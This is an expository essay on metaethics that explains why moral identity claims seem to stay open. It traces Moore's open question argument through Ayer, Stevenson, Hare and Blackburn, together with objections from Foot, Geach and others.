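# Expressivist explanations of why moral identity claims always feel open

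## Moore's open question and the first expressivist answer

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral judgments true. One of its long-running puzzles concerns moral identity claims, which are claims that being good, or right, or what one ought to do, is the same thing as having some descriptive feature. Examples are "to be good is to be pleasant" and "to be right is to have the approval of one's society". These features are descriptive in the sense that a person can accept that something has them without taking any stand for or against it. The puzzle is that such claims never seem to settle the moral question. Someone can grant that an evening would be pleasant and still ask, without sounding confused, whether it would be good. This is an open question, meaning one that a person who understands every word in it can sensibly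 ask even after granting the description.

Expressivists think moral identity claims always feel open because a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude or plan it expresses, and no description contains an attitude or a plan. The best-known versions of this explanation come from R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, who wrote from the 1950s onward. They set out to explain Moore's open question argument, which is about half a century older. Two philosophers had already tried to explain it in much the same way in the 1930s.

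### The argument of 1903

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, gave the open question argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticised philosophers who notice that good things share some other property and conclude that goodness is that property. Moore called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy and compared it to a mistake about colour. Physicists can tell us which light vibrations correspond to yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by "yellow".

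Moore left some of his premises unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* supplies them, and with pleasure as the example the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. When two expressions mean the same, any competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So a competent speaker who knows that a thing is pleasant should have nothing left to ask about whether it is good, just as someone who knows that a man is a bachelor has nothing left to ask about whether he is unmarried.
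4. But "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is a perfectly sensible question.
5. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
6. The same thing happens with "desired", "approved of", "highly evolved" and any other description put in place of "pleasant".
7. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for. So goodness is not the same property as any of these.

Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, with no parts that could define it, and a "non-natural" one, meaning that the sciences do not study it.

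This argument does not show that pleasure isn't good. An orange can be yellow without "orange" meaning "yellow", and Moore thought that "pleasure is good" is worth saying only because goodness and pleasure are different things. His favourite test case was the more complicated proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. This sounds plausible until we ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. That question is as intelligible as whether A is good, and it is plainly different from whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, which hardly anybody has ever had in mind.

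Shackel (2021), in *Constructing a Moorean 'Open Question' Argument*, points out that Moore uses the phrase "open question" in the section after the one where he makes this argument. Shackel thinks openness matters less to the argument than people suppose. On his reconstruction, a thinker considers two questions, one about goodness and one about the proposed definition, and notices that they are different thoughts. This version assumes less and is probably safer, because philosophers have found it hard to say what makes a question open. The choice between versions matters little to expressivists, since on either one thinking a thing pleasant differs from thinking it good, and somebody has to explain that difference.

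### Three things "open" can mean

People sometimes call a question open when they mean only that a competent speaker can doubt the identity. Many true identities can be doubted in this way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) notes that a person who grants that there is water in front of her can sensibly ask whether it is H2O. And if competent speakers could always see at a glance that two expressions mean the same, no analysis of a concept could be both correct and informative, which would be strange. This problem, known as the paradox of analysis, is the main reason for distrusting step 2. So the possibility of doubt shows only that an identity isn't obvious.

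A stronger claim is that the doubt remains even when someone has all the facts. Moore's defenders say that "good" differs from "water" in this respect. Someone who knows everything a chemist has established about what fills the lakes and rivers, and still wonders whether water is H2O, has missed something about the word "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) relates a version of the point from W. D. Ross, a later philosopher who broadly shared Moore's view. Ross argued that people who accept a correct analysis eventually see that it only spells out what they already meant. But a person could be convinced that pleasure is the only good thing and, however long she reflected, never come to see "pleasure is good" as a mere explication of the word. The evidence here is a thought experiment, since nobody has ever had all the facts.

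The claim that the doubt recurs for every proposed description is the hardest to establish. Each application of Moore's argument rules out only one definition, so a naturalist (a philosopher who takes moral facts to be natural facts) can always reply that the right one hasn't come up yet. The Stanford article answers that the case gets stronger as more definitions fail, and stronger still if each seems to fail because of a general gap between the moral and the non-moral, whatever its own peculiarities. This is a decent induction, but it relies on a sense that there is a general gap, and that sense is what needs explaining.

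Doubt about "good" is peculiar in that it comes back for *every* description. An explanation has to account for this recurrence and for the doubt's persistence. The mere possibility of doubt needs no special theory of morals, because people can doubt a true identity claim when they don't know the chemistry or when the analysis isn't obvious. A single open question therefore proves little, as an episode from Moore's own career shows. He had defined what one ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. Bertrand Russell pointed out that one can sensibly ask whether one ought to do what will produce the most good, and Moore gave the definition up. Both "ought" and "good" are moral terms, so the openness of that question can't be a sign of a gap between description and evaluation.

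Openness is also evidence about concepts, and doesn't by itself show that two properties differ. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts but refer to the same substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* accordingly separates the claim that moral facts are natural facts from the claim that moral sentences are synonymous with scientific ones. Steps 1 to 5 bear only on the claim about synonymy. To reach step 7, Moore also had to assume that terms with different meanings refer to different properties, and since the 1970s many philosophers have refused to grant this. Some of them think that a difference in sense between two words for the same property explains the openness well enough, without appeal to attitudes. Expressivists can give up step 7 because they want to explain a feature of moral thinking and never wanted the extra property.

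Expressivists do need the apparent openness to be genuine. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had simply assumed that "pleasure is good" is not a tautology, which a hedonist who thinks "good" means "pleasure" would deny. Moore's reply was that it doesn't look like a tautology, and certainly doesn't look like "a bachelor is an unmarried man". A determined hedonist can still insist that it is one, and if she is right, expressivists have no openness to explain.

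### Ayer and Stevenson

A. J. Ayer read *Principia Ethica* as a teenager and for a while believed all of it. By 1936, when he published *Language, Truth and Logic*, he had joined the logical positivists, who held that a statement about the world has factual meaning only if experience could in principle verify it. He still accepted Moore's argument as far as step 5, and applied it to "right" and "wrong" as well as "good", so he could not translate moral statements into verifiable ones about pleasure or approval. As a positivist, he also could not accept them as unverifiable statements about a non-natural property.

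Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic*, avoided Moore's conclusion by denying that moral words state anything. If I tell you that you acted wrongly in stealing that money, he wrote, I state no more than if I had told you that you stole it. The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. Moore's step 7 then doesn't apply, because a word that ascribes no property can't ascribe a non-natural one. Moore thought nobody could define "good" because goodness is simple, whereas Ayer thought nobody could define it in factual terms because it adds nothing factual to what is said.

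Ayer based this conclusion on the verification principle, which has not lasted. The principle is neither true by definition nor testable by experience, so by its own standard it has no factual meaning, as Ross objected in 1939. But the explanation doesn't depend on the principle, since one can reject verificationism and still think that "wrong" expresses disapproval. *Two Arguments for Emotivism* raises a more lasting objection: people have nearly always treated "good" as a word for something one can be right or wrong about, and it is odd to suppose that they misunderstood their own vocabulary for most of history.

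The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson reached a similar view by a different route, starting from what people do with moral words. His 1937 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963), sets three requirements for any account of the sense of "good" that matters in ethics. People must be able to disagree intelligently about whether a thing is good. Goodness must have what he called magnetism, meaning that someone who recognises a thing as good thereby acquires a stronger tendency to act in its favour. And scientific method alone must not be enough to discover what is good.

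Magnetism rules out the definition of "good" as "approved of by most people", which Stevenson attributed, with apologies for simplifying, to Hume. Someone can learn that most people approve of a thing and feel no pull toward it. The requirement about scientific method rules out much more, including the subtler proposal that a thing is good if most people *would* approve of it once they knew its nature and consequences. On that definition, one could in principle settle what is good by explaining the facts to everyone and counting how many approve. An aristocrat would answer that the approval of the majority, however well informed, is irrelevant, and he would not be misusing the word "good". Stevenson thought that the definition tacitly assumed a democratic ideal. He then cited Moore's open question as evidence that no set of scientifically knowable properties settles whether a thing is good.

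Stevenson held that moral judgments are mainly used to influence attitudes, whereas earlier theories had treated them as giving information about attitudes. He compared the difference to the one between irrigating a desert and describing it. Moral words suit this use because they have emotive meaning, which is a tendency, built up over the history of a word's use, to express speakers' feelings and arouse feelings in hearers. On this account, the question whether something is good stays open because asking it is asking for influence on one's attitude, and a person can still ask for that however much she knows about the thing.

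Stevenson's answer explains why the question keeps recurring, since people can always ask for influence. It is much less convincing as an account of what they are asking. A woman lying awake wondering whether her pleasant life has been a good one isn't asking anyone to influence her. Stevenson anticipated the objection that people want a truth to guide their attitudes, not persuasion, and replied that he could not find any such truth or tell what it would be about. His reply is honest, but it does not explain what the woman is doing. Later expressivists mostly dropped the talk of influence but kept the idea that moral claims express attitudes.

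They also kept magnetism, which is a bigger addition to Moore than it may appear. Moore remarked that we hardly ever think a thing good without having some attitude of will towards it, but he denied that this holds in every case, and his argument never mentions motivation. Even so, his defenders now usually appeal to the connection with action. McPherson says in *Open question argument* (2015) that the most influential defences rely on how hard it is for naturalists to explain the part that ethical concepts play in deliberation. In 1942 Moore conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but soon afterwards he said he could not imagine what had induced him to consider giving his own up.

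### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Ayer's view differs from subjectivism, the view that a moral sentence reports the speaker's attitude and is true when the speaker has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference with a spectator who can either say "I dislike that" or boo. If she is secretly delighted, saying "I dislike that" makes a false statement about herself. Booing would be insincere but not false, because a boo is not a statement. Ayer noticed that speakers often report and express an attitude at once, as when someone says "I am bored" in a weary voice. But she could also express her boredom without reporting it, by sighing as she talks about the weather.

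For example, if "Tolerance is a virtue" meant "I approve of tolerance", a listener who answered "No, you don't" would be contradicting the speaker. On Ayer's view, the speaker is expressing approval rather than reporting it, so the listener only casts doubt on her sincerity. Whether she does approve is a separate, psychological question.

This is why Ayer could apply Moore's test to subjectivism as readily as to the definition of "good" as "pleasant". If "bad" meant "disapproved of by me", a man who confessed that he sometimes approves of what is bad would contradict himself, and he does not. One can also hold without contradiction that something generally approved of is wrong. A report of an attitude is still a descriptive claim, in this case about somebody's mind, and one can accept it without sharing the attitude. Moore had recognized this in 1903, when he told moral philosophers that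 he wanted to learn from them what is good, not which actions people approve of.

Disagreement is harder for Ayer to explain. Moore had argued that if a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice are each describing their own feelings, they may both be speaking the truth, so they aren't disagreeing. Ayer admitted that on his theory they don't contradict each other either, and concluded that people never really dispute about values, only about facts. Stevenson gave a better answer, using the example of two friends, one of whom wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. Neither has said anything false, but they disagree because their preferences can't both be satisfied and each is trying to change the other's mind. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. Anyone who thinks moral sentences express attitudes can explain moral disagreement this way, but a subjectivist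 who thinks the two men are only reporting their attitudes cannot.

### The general form of the explanation

Without its verificationism and talk of influence, Ayer and Stevenson's answer is quite short. Accepting that a thing fits some description is having a belief, while judging it good is, at least in part, having an attitude in its favour. No belief of that kind logically includes the attitude, because a person can have the belief and lack the attitude without contradicting herself. So she can fully understand and accept the description and still have to decide whether to favour the thing, which is what she is doing when she asks whether it is good.

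On this account, the question of whether a bachelor is unmarried is closed, as it should be, because the question and the answer are both matters of belief, and believing that a man is a bachelor includes believing that he is unmarried. The doubt about goodness persists even with full information, and recurs with each new description, because information and descriptions change only what a person believes. If this is right, we don't need a longer list of failed definitions to show that the doubt will recur.

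Beliefs often change attitudes. A child who comes to believe that a live coal will burn him, for example, stops wanting to touch it. Stevenson claimed only that it is logically possible for two people to agree on every fact, make no error of reasoning, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say how likely this is, and the explanation of openness does not depend on its likelihood.

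The expressivist explanation does need a premise Moore would not have granted, that judging a thing good requires having an attitude toward it. Anyone who thinks a person can sincerely judge charity to be good and be wholly indifferent to it will want to reject the explanation because of this premise. How plausible the premise is depends a good deal on the kind of attitude. Ayer appealed to feelings, which come and go in a way that moral convictions don't. Hare replaced them with prescriptions, Blackburn with more settled attitudes of approval and disapproval, and Gibbard with plans, which is why Gibbard prefers to apply Moore's argument to questions about what to do.

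## Hare: a definition would remove the means of commending

Stevenson treated moral words as instruments for changing other people's attitudes. R. M. Hare, then a young philosophy tutor at Oxford, thought this was where Stevenson had gone wrong. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare remarked that Stevenson gave very little space to the question a person asks when making up her own mind, "What attitude shall I adopt?", and he warned of the dangers of the word "persuasive".

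Hare separated telling someone to do something from getting them to do it. Browning (1972), in *The Open Question Argument in Moore and Hare*, explains the difference by what counts as success. If I tell a friend to see a doctor, I have told her whether or not she goes, but I haven't succeeded in getting her to go until she does. Hare thought moral judgments were a kind of telling, unlike propaganda and persuasion, which are ways of getting people to do things.

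On this view a moral judgment conveys a prescription, which is guidance on what to do or choose. A speaker who sincerely assents to the judgment is committed to that guidance. Hare held that moral judgments entail imperatives, though he never said that they are imperatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out. For example, "She ought to apologise" entails "Let her apologise". Other value judgments guide choice by commending. Saying "That's a good hotel" guides anyone choosing a hotel towards that one, without ordering her to book it. The woman lying awake over her pleasant life no longer needs an audience, since she can be asking what to prescribe to herself.

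### The strawberry and the Royal Academy

Hare's version of Moore's argument comes in chapter 5 of the book. He thought naturalism would keep coming back, like attempts to square the circle, and he wanted a simple procedure for exposing each new variety. By naturalism he mainly meant any attempt to define a value word in purely descriptive terms. Browning quotes the chapter at length, and with Hare's strawberry the argument goes as follows:

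1. Suppose that "good strawberry" means "strawberry that is sweet, juicy, firm, red and large".
2. People say things like "This is a good strawberry because it is sweet, juicy, firm, red and large", and in saying so they commend the strawberry for having those features.
3. If the two expressions mean the same, one can replace the other. The remark then becomes "This is a sweet, juicy, firm, red and large strawberry because it is sweet, juicy, firm, red and large".
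4. Nobody can commend a strawberry by saying that.
5. So the definition would prevent us from saying something that we do say, and that other people understand. It can't be what "good strawberry" means.

The same thing happens with any noun and any description. If "good picture" meant "picture with feature C", then "pictures with C are good" would mean only that pictures with C have C. A speaker could still report that a picture has C but could no longer commend it for having C.

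Hare illustrates this loss with an example about pictures. Suppose someone defines a good picture as one that tends to arouse a recognisable feeling called admiration in members of the Royal Academy, the London institution of established artists. We might want to compliment the Academicians by saying that they have good taste in pictures, meaning that they admire good pictures and only those. Under the definition, we would only be saying that they admire the pictures they tend to admire.

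This gave Hare a two-step procedure to use on any naturalist. The first step is to check whether the proposed definition contains a covertly evaluative term, such as "normal", "satisfying" or "fundamental human needs". Hare thought that nearly all supposedly naturalistic definitions do. If the definition contains no such term, the second step is to ask the naturalist whether he ever wants to commend anything for having the feature it names. If he says yes, his own definition has made that impossible. He can hardly say no, because commending things for having that feature was the point of his theory.

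Hare's argument improves on Moore's. Moore needed competent speakers to be able to tell by reflection whether two expressions mean the same, and the paradox of analysis makes that doubtful. Hare needed only to compare what people can do with two sentences. He could also explain why every definition fails, which a list of failed definitions can't do. If "good" is defined as "C", where C is any description, then "C things are good" means only "C things are C", and nobody can commend anything by saying that.

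### How much the tautology proves

But no tautology can commend anything. Foster, in *Ethical Naturalism Revisited*, observes that in "This strawberry which is good is good" the second "good" may not commend either, even though "good" is supposed to be the main word for commending. So the repetition may be why "sweet strawberries are sweet" fails to commend. Descriptive words often commend in other sentences. A greengrocer who shouts that his strawberries are sweet and juicy is commending them.

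Hare accepted that almost any word can sometimes serve as a value word. He therefore also had to claim that calling strawberries "sweet" commends them only to people who already want sweet ones, while calling them "good" commends them because of what the word means. This may well be true, but it is a premise about the meaning of "good" that he had to add to the argument, and replacing one phrase with another doesn't establish it.

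Ordinary definitions raise a related difficulty. It is useful to tell a child "A puppy is a young dog" but not "A young dog is a young dog", even though "puppy" means "young dog". Hare anticipated this and suggested that "A puppy is a young dog" is shorthand for a remark about English, namely that this English sentence is true by definition. The corresponding remark about "A young dog is a young dog" concerns a different sentence, so the two remarks can differ in meaning even though "puppy" and "young dog" do not. He then argued that "Sweet, juicy strawberries are good" can't be shorthand of this kind, because someone who says it is commending fruit, not talking about English.

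Browning, developing an objection by Robert Holmes, replies that the sentence about puppies and the remark about English also differ in use. If a difference in use shows that "good strawberry" has no descriptive definition, it shows the same about "puppy". If "puppy" can have a descriptive definition despite the difference, the naturalist can say the same of "good strawberry". Foster makes a similar point with a geometry teacher who explains that a figure is rectangular because it has straight sides and all its angles are ninety degrees. Substituting the definition for "rectangular" makes the explanation useless, but no one concludes that rectangles are indefinable.

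These objections succeed against the substitution test on its own, but they leave a difference in what fluent speakers can still argue about. The teacher's explanation helps a pupil who hasn't mastered the word or hasn't looked at the angles. Once two people have done both, they have nothing more to discuss. But people who know English perfectly and have tasted the same strawberry can still disagree about whether being sweet makes it a good one. A naturalist who defines "good strawberry" as Hare's opponent does has to say that one of them has misunderstood a word.

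Browning has a separate answer to the Royal Academy example. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar near Paris was the standard for the metre. It would have been silly to praise the bar for being exactly a metre long, since that uses the standard to measure itself, but "metre" still had a good descriptive definition. Similarly, if the Academicians' taste is the standard for pictures, we can't use it to congratulate them on their taste. Browning admits that we normally do want to congratulate them, and concludes only that we don't normally treat them as the standard. This is a large admission, because whatever standard someone proposes for pictures, we seem able to ask whether it is a good one to judge pictures by, and nobody has a similar question about the bar.

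A naturalist might recommend that we give up such questions to get a clear standard. Hare answered that a logician can define his own technical terms as he likes, but "good" is the word he is studying, and if he gives it a new function he is studying something he made up. Foster objects that scientists have made everyday words such as "fish" more precise without being arbitrary, and that a more precise "good" could keep most of its old uses. Perhaps it could, but someone offered the redefined word would still have to decide whether to let it guide her choices.

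### Meaning and criteria

People call motor-cars, chronometers, cricket bats and pictures good for quite different reasons. Keeping accurate time, for example, makes a chronometer good but is irrelevant to a cricket bat. Hare called the features that people commend a thing for its "criteria". The criteria for applying "good" differ between classes of things, but the speaker is always commending, and Hare took this to be the word's primary meaning. If the criteria were its meaning, he argued, "good" would be a pun with a different sense for each kind of thing people choose between.

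The distinction matters most where people apply conflicting criteria to the same class. Later in the book, Hare imagines a missionary who lands on a cannibal island with a grammar book that correctly translates "good" as the cannibals' most general word of commendation. The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. They find his choices odd, but each side understands that the other is commending people. If "good" named a quality, as "red" does, the missionary would be saying that certain people are meek and the cannibals would be saying that certain people own many scalps, so they would have nothing to disagree about.

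This is what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude, and Hare adds an account of the word that makes it possible. The story also gives a reason, which the strawberry argument did not, to think that people who apply "good" by different criteria aren't just using it in different senses. But in the story the grammar book is right by stipulation. Hare thought a word's role in commending was enough to make the book right, and his critics disputed that.

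Peter Geach, who like Hare rejected Moore's non-natural property, attacked the argument from varying criteria. He held that "good" works like "big". A red book is a book and is red, but a big flea is not a flea and also big. If it were, it would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. We need the noun to know what counts as big, and the same is true of "good". I might see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and between us we learn that it is a red car. We can't learn that it is a good car this way, because no one can see that it is good before knowing what it is.

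If Geach is right, varying criteria for "good" don't show that the word has a meaning beyond description. Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, so no single multiplier gives the square of every number. Yet nobody infers that "square of" is ambiguous, or that its real function is something other than describing. "Good" could likewise describe one thing in chronometers and another in bats, provided that the noun determines which.

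Hare agreed that "good" depends on its noun. But he replied that the noun settles the criteria only if it is what he called a functional word, one that can't be fully understood without knowing what the thing is for. "Hygrometer" is a functional word because understanding it requires knowing that hygrometers measure humidity. "Man", in the sense that matters to morals, is not a functional word, since the missionary and the cannibals both know what a man is.

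Geach conceded that the step from "human act" to "good human act" was much harder than the one from "hygrometer" to "good hygrometer". He thought a purely descriptive account of a good human act could be found, though he didn't give one. He considered a would-be adulterer who learns that adultery is a bad act by that account and asks why he shouldn't commit it. Geach thought this a reasonable question, and that the only relevant answer would appeal to something the man wants. He hoped to find an answer that would hold for everyone, because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. Until somebody finds one, his approach only moves the open question from "Is it good?" to "Why should I?", which a description of the act doesn't answer either.

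### "Good" in inverted commas

Geach also pointed out that someone who calls a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat usually isn't commending him. Hare had never claimed that every use of "good" commends, and he listed several that don't, including ironic uses and ones that merely pay lip service to a convention. The most important is what he called the inverted-commas use, in which a speaker alludes to other people's value judgments without making one of her own. Someone bored by cricket can report that the batsman had a good wicket, meaning the sort of wicket that followers of cricket call good.

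This use explains why some questions about goodness are not open. An anthropologist on the cannibal island can find out by observation whether a man with forty scalps is "good" there. She can then still ask whether he is good, because she is now using the word to ask whether to commend him, and her observations show only whom the cannibals commend.

The obvious danger is that Hare can put any awkward example into this category. Browning notes that, by Hare's definition, a word not used to commend is not being used evaluatively, and finds this odd. A person who grades something by a standard she doesn't share is still, in some sense, evaluating it. The hardest cases, which later critics of expressivism have emphasized, are people who seem to judge sincerely that something is good but are not moved by the judgment.

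### No imperative from facts alone

Hare had a second argument against naturalism, and it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of "good". It rests on a rule of logic: no imperative conclusion follows from premises that contain no imperative. "Never say what is false" and "This is false" together yield "Don't say this". Take away the first premise, and the second tells you something about the statement but nothing about what to do. Combined with the claim that moral judgments entail imperatives, the rule gives this result:

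1. "You ought to return the money" entails "Return the money".
2. "You promised to return the money" is a statement of fact, so by the rule it entails no imperative.
3. If the fact about the promise entailed the moral judgment, it would also entail whatever the moral judgment entails, including "Return the money".
4. So the fact about the promise doesn't entail the moral judgment.

The second argument matters because Foster accuses Hare of treating every entailment as a definition. Hare opens the chapter after the strawberry argument by claiming to have shown that "good" can't be defined in descriptive terms, and that good-making features therefore don't entail goodness. This doesn't follow, because one term can entail another without defining it, as "bachelor" entails "male". The strawberry argument leaves open the possibility that some set of facts entails that a thing is good, even though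 no description means "good". Going by Hare's text, Foster is right, and a reader who wants to rule out the entailment has to rely on the rule about imperatives.

Foster thinks that, by Hare's own test of entailment, a statement of fact can entail a value judgment, and through it an imperative. The test is that one sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first and denies the second must have misunderstood one of them. Foster claims that someone who grants that a strawberry is ripe, sweet, juicy, firm, red and large, but denies that it is a good one, has misunderstood something. But this assumes the point in dispute. Hare's cannibals haven't misunderstood the missionary when they grant that a man is meek and deny that he is good, and someone who thinks large strawberries vulgar hasn't misunderstood "strawberry" or "good".

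The rule has had a mixed reception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "doubtless too simple" and describes some problems for Hare's attempt at a logic of imperatives. For example, "Post the letter" seems to entail "Post the letter or burn it", because nobody can obey the first without satisfying the second, yet the second sounds like terrible advice. These problems show that Hare's system was unfinished, but they don't refute the rule, since each of them starts from an imperative.

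The philosopher Philippa Foot, a contemporary of Hare's at Oxford, challenged the rule more directly. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) grants for the sake of argument that evaluations have some special feature, such as commending or entailing imperatives, but asks how anyone has shown that a conclusion can't have this feature unless the premises do too. Her counterexample is "rude", which is evaluative in the philosophers' broad sense because we use it to condemn. But it applies to behaviour that causes a certain kind of offence by showing lack of respect, such as a man keeping his hat on in someone else's house. Foot argues that anyone who grants that behaviour causes this kind of offence can't deny that it is rude. If someone called it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, whether or not this caused offence, we would take him to be merely uttering the word, not expressing a strange opinion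 about rudeness.

In 1952 Hare had allowed for words of roughly this kind, such as "tidy", whose descriptive meaning is fixed but whose evaluation can be dropped. Someone who sees nothing wrong with giving this sort of offence can call it "rude" in inverted commas, or stop using the word. Foot anticipates the second response. She says that a man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming in terms of "polite" and "rude", and that arguments with him about what is rude would then never begin. This is enough for Hare, because even if the facts about offence settle whether an act is rude, they don't settle whether to care about rudeness. Someone who asks that question by asking whether it is bad to be rude is asking an open question.

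### Decisions of principle

If facts alone never yield an imperative, something else must, and Hare called it a decision of principle. He imagines a clairvoyant man who knows all the effects of every action open to him but has so far acquired no principles of conduct. The man can choose between actions, but his knowledge of their effects doesn't settle the choice. Asked why he chose one set of effects over another, he might say that he just felt like it and might choose differently tomorrow. Or he might say that he was seeking certain effects and avoiding others. If he gives the second answer, he has begun to form a principle, because choosing effects for being of a certain kind is already acting on the principle that effects of that kind are to be chosen.

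We get most of our principles from our upbringing and later revise them. Hare compares this with learning to drive. A learner who has been taught always to signal before stopping brakes for a child without signalling, and from then on makes an exception to the rule for emergencies. She has made a decision of principle on the spur of the moment, and Hare thinks we do the same sort of thing when we make a moral judgment. Borrowing from Kant, he adds that to ask whether I ought to do something is to ask whether I will that doing it in such circumstances should become a universal law. He later based an argument for utilitarianism on this condition.

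To justify a decision completely, we would have to give its effects, the principles it followed, the effects of following those principles, and so on until we had described a whole way of life. If someone still asks "But why should I live like that?", we have nothing left to tell him, because everything relevant is already in the description. He has to decide whether to live that way. Hare considered this "the most well-founded of decisions", not an arbitrary one, because it takes account of everything that could bear on it.

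Foot found it hard to see how two people could consider all the same facts, reach opposite conclusions about whether a thing is good, and both have well-founded judgments. If a man listened to all the evidence that the earth is round and then asked why he should believe it, we would want to know how he answered the evidence. We wouldn't say that we could only invite him to make up his mind.

### Whether anything can be a criterion

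Foot's most serious objection, which underlies this complaint, is that people can't choose their own moral criteria. If having a moral principle only required commending under universal rules, a community could have a moral principle against looking at hedgehogs by the light of the moon, even while admitting that the principle was completely pointless. Foot thinks this is absurd. She argues that moral words are tied to harm, advantage, benefit and importance, much as "rude" is tied to offence. Hare had described a man who thinks torture is permissible, and with whom all argument has come to an end. Foot asks what this man said when someone pointed out that torture does harm. In her view, he can't decide for himself what counts as harm, just as he can't decide what counts as a tumour.

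In "Moral Beliefs", published the following year, she made the point with "dangerous". The word serves to warn people, but a speaker's intention to warn isn't enough to justify using it. The thing has to threaten some serious harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts that she also compared "good" with pride in this paper. A man can't intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless some special background, such as recovery from a stroke, makes it an achievement. Similarly, clasping one's hands three times an hour couldn't be a duty unless it had some connection with human good or harm.

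Hare replied in the 1960s that we are confusing what people can say with what they are likely to want. We would be astonished to meet someone who thought hand-clasping a duty, because human beings have broadly similar needs and tend to commend what serves them. On this view, the hedgehog principle is a moral principle that nobody happens to hold. It is hard to settle the matter by consulting intuitions about such people. Foot has the stronger case on "dangerous", which nobody can apply without some belief about likely harm. It is less clear whether the meaning of "good" restricts its use as firmly. If it did, the missionary's grammar book would need to record more about the cannibals' word than that they use it to commend.

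Even if Foot is right that moral criteria must have something to do with benefit and harm, someone can learn that a policy would increase suffering and still sensibly ask whether it would be bad. Foot herself allows that Nietzsche was a moralist, although he wanted to increase suffering, because he connected suffering with strength and individuality. Her limits exclude some descriptions from the argument, but to close the question she would have to show that the remaining descriptions together settle the answer. In 1958 she said only that nobody had proved they couldn't.

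In "Moral Beliefs" Foot also tried to show that everyone has reason to act on moral judgments, because the virtues benefit the person who has them. By 1972 she had given this up and held that moral considerations give reasons only to people with certain desires, such as a concern for others, which a rational person might lack. She wrote that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey its rules is a villain but isn't inconsistent. Foot still thought he could learn from the facts what is morally good, but he can then ask why he should live like that, as Hare's inquirer did.

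## Blackburn: from what we believe to what we favour

Simon Blackburn thinks that if moral judgments only stated facts, of whatever kind, Foot's villain could know all of them and still have to decide how to live. He concludes that making a moral judgment is part of deciding how to live. In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), he says Moore was right that moralizing differs from describing, but wrong to turn the difference into a mystery about a special object of thought.

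### Inputs and outputs

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn pictures a person's moral sensibility as a device whose input is how she takes the situation to be and whose output is an attitude, or a pressure on her attitudes and choices. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, explain the difference between input and output by their "direction of fit". A belief has to fit the world, so it tends to go away when the believer finds evidence against it, whereas a desire tends to make a person change the world to fit it. Someone who finds her bath cold stops believing that it is hot, but if she wants it hot, she turns on the tap. Blackburn counts moral judgments as outputs, though he has in mind a person's stable concerns rather than her passing wants.

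Openness follows because a description specifies an input, and people can respond to the same input in different ways. *All Souls Night*, Blackburn's reply to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, gives the example of a bull in a field. Blackburn is afraid of bulls, so the bull gives him a reason to take a detour. A young Spaniard might see it as a chance to pirouette. They agree about what is in the field, and telling them more about the bull only enlarges the input. So someone can grant any description of a thing and still ask whether it is good, because she is asking which output to give.

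The question stays open even if the description includes the person who is responding. If we add that she admires pirouetting at bulls, she can respond to that too, perhaps by wishing that she admired something safer. Blackburn also points out that we don't normally reason from premises about our own desires. His reason for the detour is the bull. His fear explains why he treats the bull as a reason, but he isn't thinking about his fear.

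The word "device" makes the transition sound more mechanical than Blackburn intends, and he warns that it isn't a chute or conveyor belt. He imagines a bully at a boarding school who teases Jimmy, a shy newcomer. As Ross and Turner explain the example, several general concerns, such as a concern that nobody should suffer, come between the belief that Jimmy frightens easily and the judgment that teasing him is wrong. Upbringing and argument can change these concerns. The bully may share all his critics' beliefs about Jimmy but either lack the concerns or let other attitudes override them.

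John McDowell, Blackburn's long-standing opponent, denies that we can separate the input from the output. He thinks that a well brought-up person sees that the teasing is wrong, much as she sees colours, and that seeing this is already being moved to stop it. Philosophers sometimes call such a state, half belief and half desire, a "besire". Blackburn objects that this gives the bully a perfect defence, because he can say that he sees the teasing as fine and that his critics are blind. Ross and Turner, who are broadly on Blackburn's side, think the objection fails, because McDowell holds that training can change what people see, as it can teach someone to hear jazz as more than noise. They are probably right, and the dispute over besires is unresolved. But the bully and his critics can agree that Jimmy is shy and frightened without agreeing about the teasing, and this is enough to leave the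 question open between them.

### Why another kind of fact would not help

Blackburn argues in *Ruling Passions* that Moore gained nothing by making goodness a non-natural property. If a moral belief is simply a belief about how the world is, then once we have settled it, we still have to decide how much importance to give it and what to do about it, as we do with any fact. If philosophers established that keeping promises has a non-natural property, a person could accept their finding and still ask why it should matter to her. Blackburn made the same complaint to Dall'Agnol, saying that we are normally interested in things like pleasures and pains, and that Moore never explained why we should be interested in a further, very peculiar fact.

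Parfit believed in irreducible truths about what we ought to do and have reason to do, and he thought these truths leave no such question. If someone accepts that she ought to keep her promise, he argued, then asking whether to take account of this is asking whether she should do what she should do, which is hardly an open question.

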